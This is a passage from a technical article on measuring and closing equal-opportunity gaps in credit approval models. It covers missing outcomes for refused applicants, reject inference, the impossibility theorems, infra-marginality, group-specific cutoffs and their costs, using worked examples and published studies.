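| TPR measured on past loans | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True TPR | 0.676 | 0.80 |

The measured EOD is 0, but the true EOD is −0.124, which is outside the common band of ±0.1. For each group,

true TPR = old TPR × (new model's approval rate among qualified people the old policy approved) + (1 − old TPR) × (its approval rate among qualified people the old policy refused)

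Past loans reveal only one of these two approval rates. The other has more weight in the group that the old policy treated worse, usually the group the audit is about. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a new model approved many of the people the old policy wrongly refused, a test on past loans would not count those approvals.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

There are four main ways to find out about, or at least limit, the number of refused applicants who would have repaid.

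**Credit-bureau records.** Some refused applicants get a similar loan from another lender, and a credit bureau may have a record of how they repaid it. Suppose the example lender finds such loans for 200 of its 540 refused protected applicants, of whom 80 repaid, and for 650 of its 1,300 refused unprotected applicants, of whom 390 repaid. Leaving out the other refused applicants gives an EOD of −0.042. Assuming that they would have repaid at the same rates as those with records gives −0.130. The true EOD is −0.08, and the second estimate overstates the gap because the applicants who found credit elsewhere were better risks than those who didn't. The other lender's terms may also have differed.

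**Reject inference.** This is the credit industry's name for predicting refused applicants' outcomes, usually from the records of approved ones. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors affect the measured gap. Their formula for equal opportunity simplifies to

measured TPR = true TPR × (actual number of qualified applicants ÷ number counted as qualified)

If the prediction model underestimates how many refused applicants would have repaid, the lender appears to have wrongly refused fewer of them. For example, if it predicts that 90 of the refused protected applicants would have repaid, when 140 would have, the group's measured TPR is 0.72 × 500/450 = 0.80, and the example lender's EOD appears to be zero. A lender that trains its approval model to reduce the measured gap could exploit such errors without helping anyone.

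Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a small true gap. Roughly, the true gap is within 0.10 if the measured gap and the distortion from prediction errors are each within 0.05. These limits are lower if the model overestimates how many refused applicants would repay. The lender cannot observe the prediction errors, so the researchers estimate them by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. In partly simulated tests, an approval policy trained this way was about as fair as one trained with everyone's true outcome. The method assumes that the data include everything relevant to both the decision and repayment. It could fail if, for example, a loan officer refused people because of something said in an interview.

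Two other papers provide evidence that reject inference is hard. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) tested it with data from a randomized trial that represented all borrowers and found that it had only modest potential to improve credit scoring. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) examined a statistical solution that needs a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but plays no part in approval once the outcome and the applicant's other characteristics are taken into account. Neither of the paper's two credit datasets had a usable one. Bücker argues that this is to be expected, since a lender trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it.

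A model's agreement with past refusals also doesn't show that those refusals were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a model trained on approved Malaysian businesses to 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But the test had no data on whether any refused business would have repaid, so it cannot show how many refusals were mistakes.

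**Randomized approvals.** A lender can approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. With a share of 10%, the example lender would make 54 extra loans to protected applicants and 130 to unprotected ones. About 14 and 60 of these borrowers would repay, and multiplying by ten gives the 140 and 600 it needs. This is the most direct method, but about 110 of the 184 extra borrowers would default, which harms them as well as the lender. The estimate is also imprecise. The EOD would be −0.133 if 18 of the 54 protected borrowers repaid instead of 14, and −0.017 if 10 did. A lender could reduce the harm by leaving out the riskiest applicants, but it would then have to assume how many of them would repay.

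**Bounds.** An analyst can work out the EOD for every possible set of missing outcomes instead of guessing them. If anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants would have repaid, the example lender's EOD lies between −0.60 and +0.35, a range too wide to be useful. If we assume that between 20% and 50% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the EOD lies between −0.331 and −0.018. We can then conclude that the protected group is worse off, but not whether the gap is within 0.10.

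More refined bounds use each applicant's recorded characteristics. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, and found racial inequity in who received it that unrecorded factors could not explain unless they mattered more than important recorded ones. In lending, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) compared how well a credit score ranked applicants with below-median incomes and those with above-median incomes. The score seemed to rank the poorer group slightly better, at 0.616 against 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Allowing for modest unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants widened these figures to ranges of 0.581 to 0.654 for the poorer group and 0.567 to 0.653 for the richer one, so the data no longer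 showed a difference.

The table applies each method to the example lender, using the assumptions above.

| Method | Protected TPR | Unprotected TPR | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes (unknown to the lender) | 0.720 | 0.800 | −0.080 |
| Only the loans it made | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bureau records, counting only people found | 0.818 | 0.860 | −0.042 |
| Bureau records, scaled up to everyone refused | 0.625 | 0.755 | −0.130 |
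| Reject inference, too pessimistic about the protected group | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Random approval of 10%, if repayments match expectations | 0.720 | 0.800 | −0.080 |
| Bounds, if 20% to 50% of refused applicants would repay | 0.571 to 0.769 | 0.787 to 0.902 | −0.331 to −0.018 |

A lender that wants a reliable EOD should probably randomize some approvals, at least for applicants just below the approval cutoff, and use credit bureau records to narrow the range for the rest. If it can do neither, reporting a range based on stated assumptions is more honest than reporting a single figure from reject inference. An analyst who also has to infer race faces uncertainty about both applicants' race and whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

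### Subtracting

The last step is to subtract one group's TPR from the other's, and the order varies between toolkits and papers. AIF360 puts the protected group first, as in the definition of the EOD. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.equal_opportunity_diff* subtracts the rate of the second group the user enters from that of the first. In its worked example the TPRs are 1 and 2/3, so the result is +0.33, but it would be −0.33 if the groups were entered in the other order. Kallus and colleagues subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's. Fairlearn reports the gap without a sign.

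The result also changes when modellers code default as 1. Dudík and colleagues do this, so they measure wrongful refusals with the false-positive rate.

| Convention | Result for the example lender |
|---|---|
| AIF360, with repayment coded as 1 | −0.08 |
| Holistic AI | −0.08 or +0.08, depending on the order of entry |
| Kallus and colleagues | +0.08 |
| Fairlearn, TPR difference with repayment coded as 1 | 0.08 |
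| Fairlearn, FPR difference with default coded as 1 | 0.08 |

One quick check for coding errors is whether the TPR's denominator equals the number of people who would repay. If it equals the number who would default, the software is computing a different rate.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the analyst must also choose which ones to compare. Suppose the example lender has a third group with 200 qualified applicants and approves 168 of them, a TPR of 0.84. Using the original unprotected group as the reference gives two EODs, −0.08 and +0.04, both within a tolerance of ±0.1. The largest gap between any two groups is 0.12, which exceeds that tolerance. Pooling the protected group with the new one and comparing them with the reference group gives an EOD of −0.046. Pooling is the worst choice because a high TPR in one group can mask a low TPR in another.

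The largest pairwise gap can be calculated without deciding in advance which group is privileged. Reporting every group's TPR lets readers calculate that gap or compare each group with a reference group of their choice.

An analyst who compares groups by one characteristic at a time can also miss gaps between groups defined by a combination, such as race and sex. Suppose two racial groups each include 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women. The lender approves 60 of the men and 80 of the women in one group, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women in the other. The TPR is 0.70 for each race and each sex, so both EODs are zero, but the TPR for men differs by 20 percentage points between the two racial groups, as does the TPR for women.

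Checking every combination produces many groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) combined race, gender and age in 2019 data from three large US mortgage lenders and had 115 groups even after dropping those with less than 0.1% of applicants. That makes 6,555 possible pairs. Some of those groups will have few qualified applicants, so the largest gap will often be large by chance alone. It is more practical to choose a few combinations in advance, based on where there is reason to expect unfair treatment, and to publish the number of qualified applicants in each.

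## What a gap in true-positive rates can and cannot show

Suppose a lender has solved these data problems and finds an EOD of −0.33, meaning that its approval rate for qualified applicants is 33 percentage points lower in the protected group. This gap can arise even if the lender doesn't hold protected applicants to a higher standard and its score doesn't underrate them.

### A large gap from an accurate score and one cutoff

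A second invented lender scores applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. The only possible scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.7. The score is calibrated, which means that in every group, 90% of applicants with a 0.9 would repay, and 50% of those with a 0.5. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

| Per 100 applicants | Protected group | Unprotected group |
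|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 (approved) | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, would repay | 36 | 72 |
| Score of 0.5 (refused) | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, would repay | 30 | 10 |
| All who would repay | 66 | 82 |
| TPR | 36/66 = 0.55 | 72/82 = 0.88 |

The EOD is −0.33, even though the lender ignores group membership and its scores are right on average in both groups. The gap arises because 30 of the 66 qualified protected applicants have the low score, compared with 10 of the 82 qualified unprotected applicants. The AOD is also −0.33, so switching to it wouldn't help.

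The score also ranks applicants about equally well in the two groups, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, counting ties as half. It is 0.71 in the protected group and 0.72 in the unprotected group.

An EOD of zero can be just as misleading. If this lender randomly turned away 38% of the unprotected applicants with a score of 0.9, both TPRs would be 0.55. The EOD would then be zero, even though the lender would be treating people with the same score differently because of their group.

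### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The example is an instance of a general conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a score might have to meet:

- It is calibrated within each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

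Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions for a risk score, which are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who are actually positive, and equal average scores across groups for people who are actually negative. The last two resemble equal TPRs and equal FPRs, but they apply to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

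The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who would repay, and x the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

In the example, x is 4.56 × (1 − y) for the unprotected group and 1.94 × (1 − y) for the protected group. If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

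Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either the score is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. But a tolerance of 0.1 is too loose to guarantee either. With the example's base rates, suppose that people who would repay score 0.80 on average in the protected group and 0.90 in the unprotected group. By the formula, people who would default then average 0.39 and 0.46, respectively. Both gaps are within 0.1, although the score is far from perfect and the base rates are 16 percentage points apart.

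Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about yes-or-no decisions. She was writing about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The company that makes it replied that those it rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, a property called predictive parity. Both were correct. In lending, predictive parity means that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. If PPV (positive predictive value) is that share, then in every group

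FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, unless the lender makes no mistaken approvals or approves nobody. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable once the tool had the same PPV for both groups.

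Real credit scores show a similar conflict. Hendren, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. They found that racial gaps in scores understate the gaps in missed payments, so by the standard of calibration the scores are too generous to Black consumers. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports the team's comparison of people with spotless repayment records both before and after they were scored at age 25. Among them, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower than White consumers on average. Lowering Black consumers' scores to improve calibration would widen that gap.

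### What the theorems leave possible

Neither theorem rules out equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. Under Chouldechova's equation, two groups can have the same PPV and the same TPR as long as their FPRs differ. With the example's base rates, a PPV of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.88 in both groups would mean FPRs of 0.19 for the protected group and 0.44 for the unprotected group. The lender would need a more predictive score for the protected group to achieve this.

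Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a calibrated score with one cutoff can sometimes give equal TPRs and equal FPRs. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because it requires the decisions to have equal error rates but doesn't require equal average scores. A suitable score exists if some set of decisions has equal error rates across groups and, within each group, the repayment rate is at least the cutoff among approved applicants and below it among refused applicants.

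The two-score lender narrowly fails to meet these conditions for equalizing both rates, but it can equalize the TPRs alone. It randomly picks 40 of the 60 protected applicants with a score of 0.5 and pools them with the 40 who have a 0.9. Of these 80 people, 56 would repay, so the lender can give them all a calibrated score of 0.70, and it approves them. The protected group's TPR rises to 56/66, or 0.85. The lender then moves about 3% of the unprotected applicants with a 0.9 into a pool with those who have a 0.5, which lowers that group's TPR to 0.85. The EOD is now zero, and the lender still uses a calibrated score and one cutoff.

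But the lender did this by discarding information. Forty strong applicants now look no better than the weaker ones in their pool, so they could miss out on a good interest rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) finds that this problem is general. Calibration is compatible with only one constraint on error rates, such as equal FNRs, and an algorithm that satisfies both does no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

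Better data is a more attractive solution. Reich and Vijaykumar show that their conditions are easier to meet when the data is more informative. In a lending test that compared applicants with different educational backgrounds, their method gave higher profits and more loans to creditworthy people than the common practice of leaving out sensitive information.

Lenders are likely to face the conflict even if they never aim for calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model trained only to predict accurately will often be calibrated by group. If base rates differ, a lender with a good model and one cutoff should therefore expect some gap in its error rates.

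### The infra-marginality objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that such gaps are a poor measure of fairness. In their view, a fair lender estimates each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and applies the same cutoff to everyone. To check this, one should look at applicants at the margin, who only just get or miss a loan. A TPR instead averages over everyone who would repay, including people far from the cutoff, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group, and two groups will rarely have the same distribution. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

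A revised version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), uses diabetes screening to illustrate the problem. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans in their data have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. Equalizing these rates would require different cutoffs, which would leave members of both groups worse off, because doctors would miss some Asian Americans at relatively high risk and screen some White Americans who don't need it.

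Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for "almost every" set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest total benefit fails to equalize FPRs. This result also covers equal opportunity, since the FPR measures wrongful refusals when default is coded as 1. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning that a randomly drawn set of distributions has zero probability of being an exception.

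The theorem shows that exact equality would be a coincidence, but it doesn't determine how large the gap will be, and many distributions give a gap smaller than 0.1. It is therefore a weaker objection to a tolerance band than to a requirement of exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate equality, and the two-score example supports them, since its gap of 0.33 involves no unfairness by their standard. But that critique has to be argued case by case, because the theorem covers only exact equality.

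The diabetes example also makes the objection look stronger than it is for lending. An unnecessary test and a missed diagnosis both harm the patient, so the cutoff can be chosen for the patient's benefit. A lender usually chooses the cutoff that is best for its profits, which don't include the opportunity a qualified applicant loses when denied a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank's best cutoff may not be society's. They also accept that different standards for different groups might sometimes improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they don't think equalizing error rates is a good way to find those standards.

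### Who should pay for the uncertainty?

Hardt and colleagues' main reply to this objection is that the decision maker should bear the burden of uncertainty. In the two-score example, a single cutoff puts that burden on the 30 qualified protected applicants who score 0.5, because the lender can't tell them apart from the 30 who would default. Equal opportunity would move the burden to the lender, giving it a reason to collect better information.

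Corbett-Davies and Goel have a good answer to one of the argument's two parts. A difference in error rates doesn't show that the lender has worse information about one group. In COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, they predicted violent reoffending about equally well for Black and White defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalize the FPRs by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, which lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The pooled score above closed the lender's gap in much the same way.

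The claim about incentives is better supported. To meet equal opportunity with the pooled score, the lender has to approve 40 more protected applicants, 20 of whom would default. A score that could identify those 20 would save the lender a lot of money, so a lender that pays for its own losses has a strong reason to look for one. Under a single cutoff, the lender would gain less from better information about a small group and might not look for it.

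Whether the lender should pay is a moral question. Someone who thinks fairness means judging everyone by the same standard of risk will see nothing wrong with the two-score lender, but someone who believes people who would repay have an equal claim to a loan will object to its 0.33 gap, even though the lender has made no mistake.

### Thin and noisy credit files

Measured risk depends partly on what the lender knows, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out, although the infra-marginality objection treats each group's distribution of risk as a fact about the group. Suppose that fuller records would let the two-score lender divide the 60 protected applicants who score 0.5 into 30 who score 0.9 and 30 who score 0.1. The same 66 people would repay, but the lender would approve 63 of them. The group's TPR would be 0.95 and the EOD would be +0.08, so missing information would account for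 the protected group's entire original shortfall.

If the lender knew nothing about individual protected applicants, it would have to give them all the group's average score of 0.66. That score would be calibrated but below the cutoff, so the group's TPR would be zero. Missing information pulls scores towards the group's average, so it tends to hurt qualified people when the average is below the cutoff and help them when it is above.

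A lender can deliberately discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its scores only on postal area, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants from high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The equal opportunity difference could reveal this discrimination even though a calibration test would not.

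The best evidence on how much information matters comes from US mortgages. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, using credit records for 50 million people. To deal with the selective labels problem, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the two years after applying for a mortgage. Nearly all the refused applicants had other debts. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

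The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. To test whether a better model could close the gap, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from each applicant's credit report. Using separate models for each group made almost no difference, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight in training. Differences in the contents of credit files explained 46% to 53% of the gap in AUC. For example, the score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

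The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Adding records of payday loans didn't reduce it. The researchers suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict no matter how complete their credit files are.

Blattner and Nelson also built an economic model of how lenders decide, to estimate the effects of the noise. In the model, the random error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who were worth lending to but had been refused.

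These figures are for approval rates, so they don't show how much the EOD would change. They also come from a simulation that holds everything else about the mortgage market constant. But they make it hard to attribute a TPR gap entirely to real differences in risk. Lenders also share responsibility for thin files, since people who can't get loans build less credit history.

### The same data from different causes

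Hardt and colleagues proved that no statistical test, however sophisticated, can reliably separate fair gaps from unfair ones using only outcomes, group membership and scores. They constructed two situations that produce identical data but that most people would judge differently.

Let A be +1 for the unprotected group and −1 for the protected group, with equal numbers in each. Let Y be +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. The base rates are 88% and 12%, which are unrealistically far apart but keep the mathematics simple.

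**Situation 1: profiling.** The lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a measure of financial activity, equal to Y plus random noise, so it depends on group only through repayment. The other is something like the language the applicant speaks at home, which reveals A but says nothing more about repayment. The most accurate score adds the two together:

score = A + Y + noise

In effect, the lender gives unprotected applicants a one-point bonus and protected applicants a one-point penalty.

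In the second situation, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth, which directly determines the chance of repaying. The unprotected group is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, and knowing the applicant's group would not improve it.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth to match A + Y + noise exactly. In both situations, someone with score r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, the TPR is 0.98 for the unprotected group and 0.50 for the protected group, so the EOD is −0.48 in both situations. The AOD, the AUC and any calibration test also give the same result in both, since they use the same data.

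Equalizing the error rates means subtracting A from the score, which brings both TPRs to 0.84. In the first situation, this removes the penalty for the language applicants speak at home. In the second, it gives poorer applicants from the protected group extra points because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Some people would support both changes, but the two changes need different justifications.

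Access to the applicants' other characteristics doesn't solve the problem by itself. The same person could have all three characteristics, with wealth equal to the sum of the other two, and the data would fit either explanation. An investigator has to know from outside the data what the characteristics mean and how they affect repayment, for example from research on why borrowers default.

### Following up a gap

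A reliable EOD of −0.33 shows that qualified applicants in the protected group go without loans more often than other qualified applicants, which matters to them whatever the cause. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the lender discriminates, or even that its model is flawed.

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The lender applies a higher standard to the protected group | Repayment among people who only just got a loan | Protected borrowers repay more often |
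| The score underrates the protected group | Repayment at each score | Protected applicants repay more often at the same score |
| The group's credit files are less informative | The gap among applicants with similarly full files | The gap is much smaller |
| The lender ignores useful information | A new model that includes it | More qualified protected applicants get approved |
| The model uses something as a stand-in for group membership | Whether it predicts repayment within each group | It does not |

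Errors in the record of who repaid, discussed in the previous section, can distort nearly all of these checks, so it makes sense to look for them first. A gap may also have several causes at once.

The two-score lender would pass the first two checks. If fuller files and better use of existing information didn't narrow the gap, it would come from a real difference between the groups in the distribution of predictable risk. The lender would then have to decide whether to accept more defaults so that qualified protected applicants had the same chance of a loan as other qualified applicants.

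## Closing the gap in loan approvals

A lender that wants equal TPRs can keep its existing credit score and change only the cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this at the lowest cost and tested the method on American credit scores. The method requires a different cutoff for each group, and US lenders cannot safely set cutoffs by race, but they can also narrow the gap without considering an applicant's group.

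### A separate cutoff for each group

When a lender lowers its cutoff, it approves more people who would repay and more who would default, so its TPR and FPR both rise. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one group's TPR (vertical axis) against its FPR (horizontal axis) at every possible cutoff. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. A score no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and a more predictive score gives a curve that bows further above it.

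Equal opportunity requires the groups to be at the same height on their own curves. To find the best cutoffs, the lender can:

1. choose a target TPR;
2. find the point at that height on each group's curve and read off the cutoff;
3. add up what those cutoffs cost in extra defaults and lost good loans;
4. repeat this for other targets and keep the cheapest.

The search is quick because the cost is a bowl-shaped function of the target. Once the cost starts to rise in one direction, no target further that way has a lower cost.

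Suppose the example lender uses a cutoff of 600 points for everyone, which gives the two groups TPRs of 0.72 and 0.80. It earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,500 on each default, for a total profit of $2.16 million. The table compares three targets using invented ROC curves.

| Target TPR | Protected group's cutoff and FPR | Unprotected group's cutoff and FPR | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
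| 0.72 | 600, 0.20 | 640, 0.19 | $75,000 |
| 0.76 | 580, 0.25 | 620, 0.24 | $47,500 |
| 0.80 | 560, 0.32 | 600, 0.30 | $50,000 |

At the cheapest target, 0.76, 20 more qualified protected applicants get loans, but 120 qualified unprotected applicants lose them. A target of 0.80 costs another $2,500. At that target, 40 more qualified protected applicants get loans and no qualified applicants lose them, though 60 more protected borrowers default, compared with 25 more at 0.76. The EOD is zero in every row, so the lender can't use it to choose between these targets. A lender that minimizes only cost may close the gap mostly by refusing qualified unprotected applicants.

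Closing only part of the gap is much cheaper. If the lender lowers the protected group's cutoff to 580 and leaves the other at 600, the EOD is −0.04 and the cost is $17,500. Lowering the protected group's cutoff further to bring the EOD to zero costs another $32,500, because the additional applicants approved are less likely to repay. The width of the tolerance band therefore directly affects how much a lender has to spend.

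The method needs only scores, group membership and outcomes, so a lender can apply it to a score it bought from someone else. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is close to the best possible predictor, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy the criterion. A score works much better than a yes-or-no recommendation. With only the recommendation, the example lender would have to randomly approve two in seven of the protected applicants it would otherwise refuse to reach a TPR of 0.80. That would add about 114 defaults, compared with 60 when it uses the score.

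But the lender has to know the ROC curves. The points at 580 and 560 describe protected applicants whom it has always refused, so it has no repayment records for them. Unless it estimates well how many would have repaid, the new cutoffs will miss their target.

### Why equalized odds may need a lottery

With one fixed cutoff per group, a lender can equalize both the TPRs and the FPRs only where the two ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one.

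At a target TPR of 0.76, for example, the lender's FPRs are 0.25 for the protected group and 0.24 for the unprotected group. It can't lower the protected group's FPR without rejecting more qualified protected applicants, so it has to raise the unprotected group's FPR without changing the TPR, which it can do with a lottery. Suppose it approves every unprotected applicant above 640, refuses every one below 600 and tosses a coin for those in between. The group's TPR and FPR are then halfway between those for cutoffs of 600 and 640, so the TPR is still 0.76 but the FPR rises to 0.245. A lottery over a wider range of scores could raise the FPR to 0.25 and satisfy equalized odds.

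The lender has achieved this by making worse decisions about the unprotected group. In general, equalized odds prevents a lender from making more accurate predictions for any group than for the one it predicts worst. Equal opportunity avoids this because each group can stay on its own ROC curve.

### What the criteria cost in a test on credit scores

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

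"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" considers a hypothetical lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. One default therefore costs the lender as much as about 4.6 good loans earn (82/18). On the 2003 credit scores, the break-even point is a score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
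| One common cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one common cutoff, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people who would not default. Closing that gap cost 6.5 percentage points of profit compared with the common cutoff. Equalized odds cost far more because the scores predicted default best for White people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Demographic parity cost the most and reversed the gap, so that among people who would not default, Black people were more likely to qualify than others.

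The ranking of the criteria is more informative than the profit percentages. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account, partly because its high rate makes the differences between the criteria easier to see. At a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on a new loan was about 2%. The profit calculation also leaves out loan size and interest rates, so it doesn't allow for lenders charging riskier borrowers more.

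We also can't tell from these scores what equal opportunity would cost lenders today. The scores predate the 2008 financial crisis and describe people with credit files, who may differ from the people who apply to a given lender. A modern lender may also use income, bank transactions or other information that predicts repayment better than a single score. Hardt and colleagues expected better prediction to make equal opportunity less costly for lenders.

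More recent work by the Philadelphia Fed finds the same basic pattern between neighbourhoods. At any common cutoff, applicants from low- and moderate-income areas have a lower TPR than other applicants, and more sophisticated models don't remove the gap. A lower cutoff for those areas narrows the gap but raises their FPR, so more of their residents default. The researchers assume that a lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one default, so it breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid, close to the 82% in the older study. They report similar results for other ratios. They also had to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the size of the gap depends partly on those estimates.

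### When extra approvals lower later scores

A lower cutoff also affects the same people's next credit applications. Liu and colleagues showed that equal opportunity can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or reduce it, depending on how far the lender has to lower the cutoff.

Jorgensen and colleagues used a gain of 75 points for a repaid loan and a loss of 150 for a default. At those values, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A lender that breaks even at 80% refuses people whose chances are between 67% and 80%, although a loan would probably improve their scores. Approving them costs the lender money but raises the group's average score. If the lender also has to approve people with less than a two-thirds chance, those loans lower the average, and enough of them would leave the group worse off than it was with the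 original cutoff.

The example lender has already passed that point. To reach a TPR of 0.80, it lends to 100 more protected applicants, of whom 40 repay and 60 default. With the same point values, their scores change by an average of (40 × 75 − 60 × 150) / 100 = −60 points. A lower score makes the next loan harder to get, so the lender could close the gap this year and face a larger difference in repayment chances later.

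Errors in the score can change this conclusion. If a score understates how likely a group is to repay, the people just below its cutoff are better risks than they seem, and lending to them is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues found that such measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria work well.

### Would lenders predict better or worse?

Hardt and colleagues expect equal opportunity to give lenders a reason to improve their predictions, because a lender that can't identify a group's qualified applicants pays for the extra defaults itself.

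Fu, Aseri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. They compare equal opportunity with a rule that lenders must ignore group membership, and they let the lender choose how much to spend on accuracy. In their model, the same algorithm always separates good and bad risks better in the unprotected group. To illustrate the starting point, they apply one cutoff to ten applicants from each group, which gives TPRs of 71.4% and 50%.

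When the lender ignores group membership, it can take full advantage of a more accurate algorithm. Under equal opportunity, it has to reject some fairly safe applicants from the unprotected group or accept some riskier ones from the protected group. It therefore earns less from the same improvement and spends less on accuracy. If lending is risky enough, it responds to its poorer predictions by raising both groups' cutoffs. Fewer qualified people in each group then get loans, and everyone is worse off even though equal opportunity holds.

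Fu and colleagues also let the algorithm learn more about a group as the lender approved more of its members. This didn't fix the problem with equal opportunity, because fewer approvals meant slower learning. They got the same result for accuracy when they assumed that equal opportunity encouraged more protected applicants to become good risks.

The two arguments differ mainly in what the lender can spend its money on. With one cutoff, the two-score lender from the previous section refuses all 60 protected applicants who score 0.5. A perfect test could find the 30 who would repay, gaining the lender 30 good loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender approves 40 of the 60, and 20 default. The same test could avoid those 20 defaults without reducing the number of qualified people approved. At a break-even point of 70%, a default costs 7/3 as much as a good loan earns. Avoiding 20 defaults is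 therefore worth about 47 good loans, so the test is more valuable under equal opportunity.

Better information about the unprotected group has the opposite effect. If it lets the lender approve more qualified unprotected applicants, the lender also has to approve more protected applicants to keep the TPRs equal, and some of those additional borrowers will default. This is closer to what Fu and colleagues assume, since the lender in their model can't spend only on the group it predicts poorly.

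Real lenders can do some of both, for example by buying rent records for people with thin credit files and improving a general model that mostly helps them assess people with long histories. Blattner and Nelson found that the contents of credit files explain about half of the accuracy gap in mortgage lending, which suggests that targeted spending could be worthwhile. But neither side observed how lenders responded to an equal opportunity rule, so its effect on investment remains uncertain.

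### Is there really a trade-off with accuracy?

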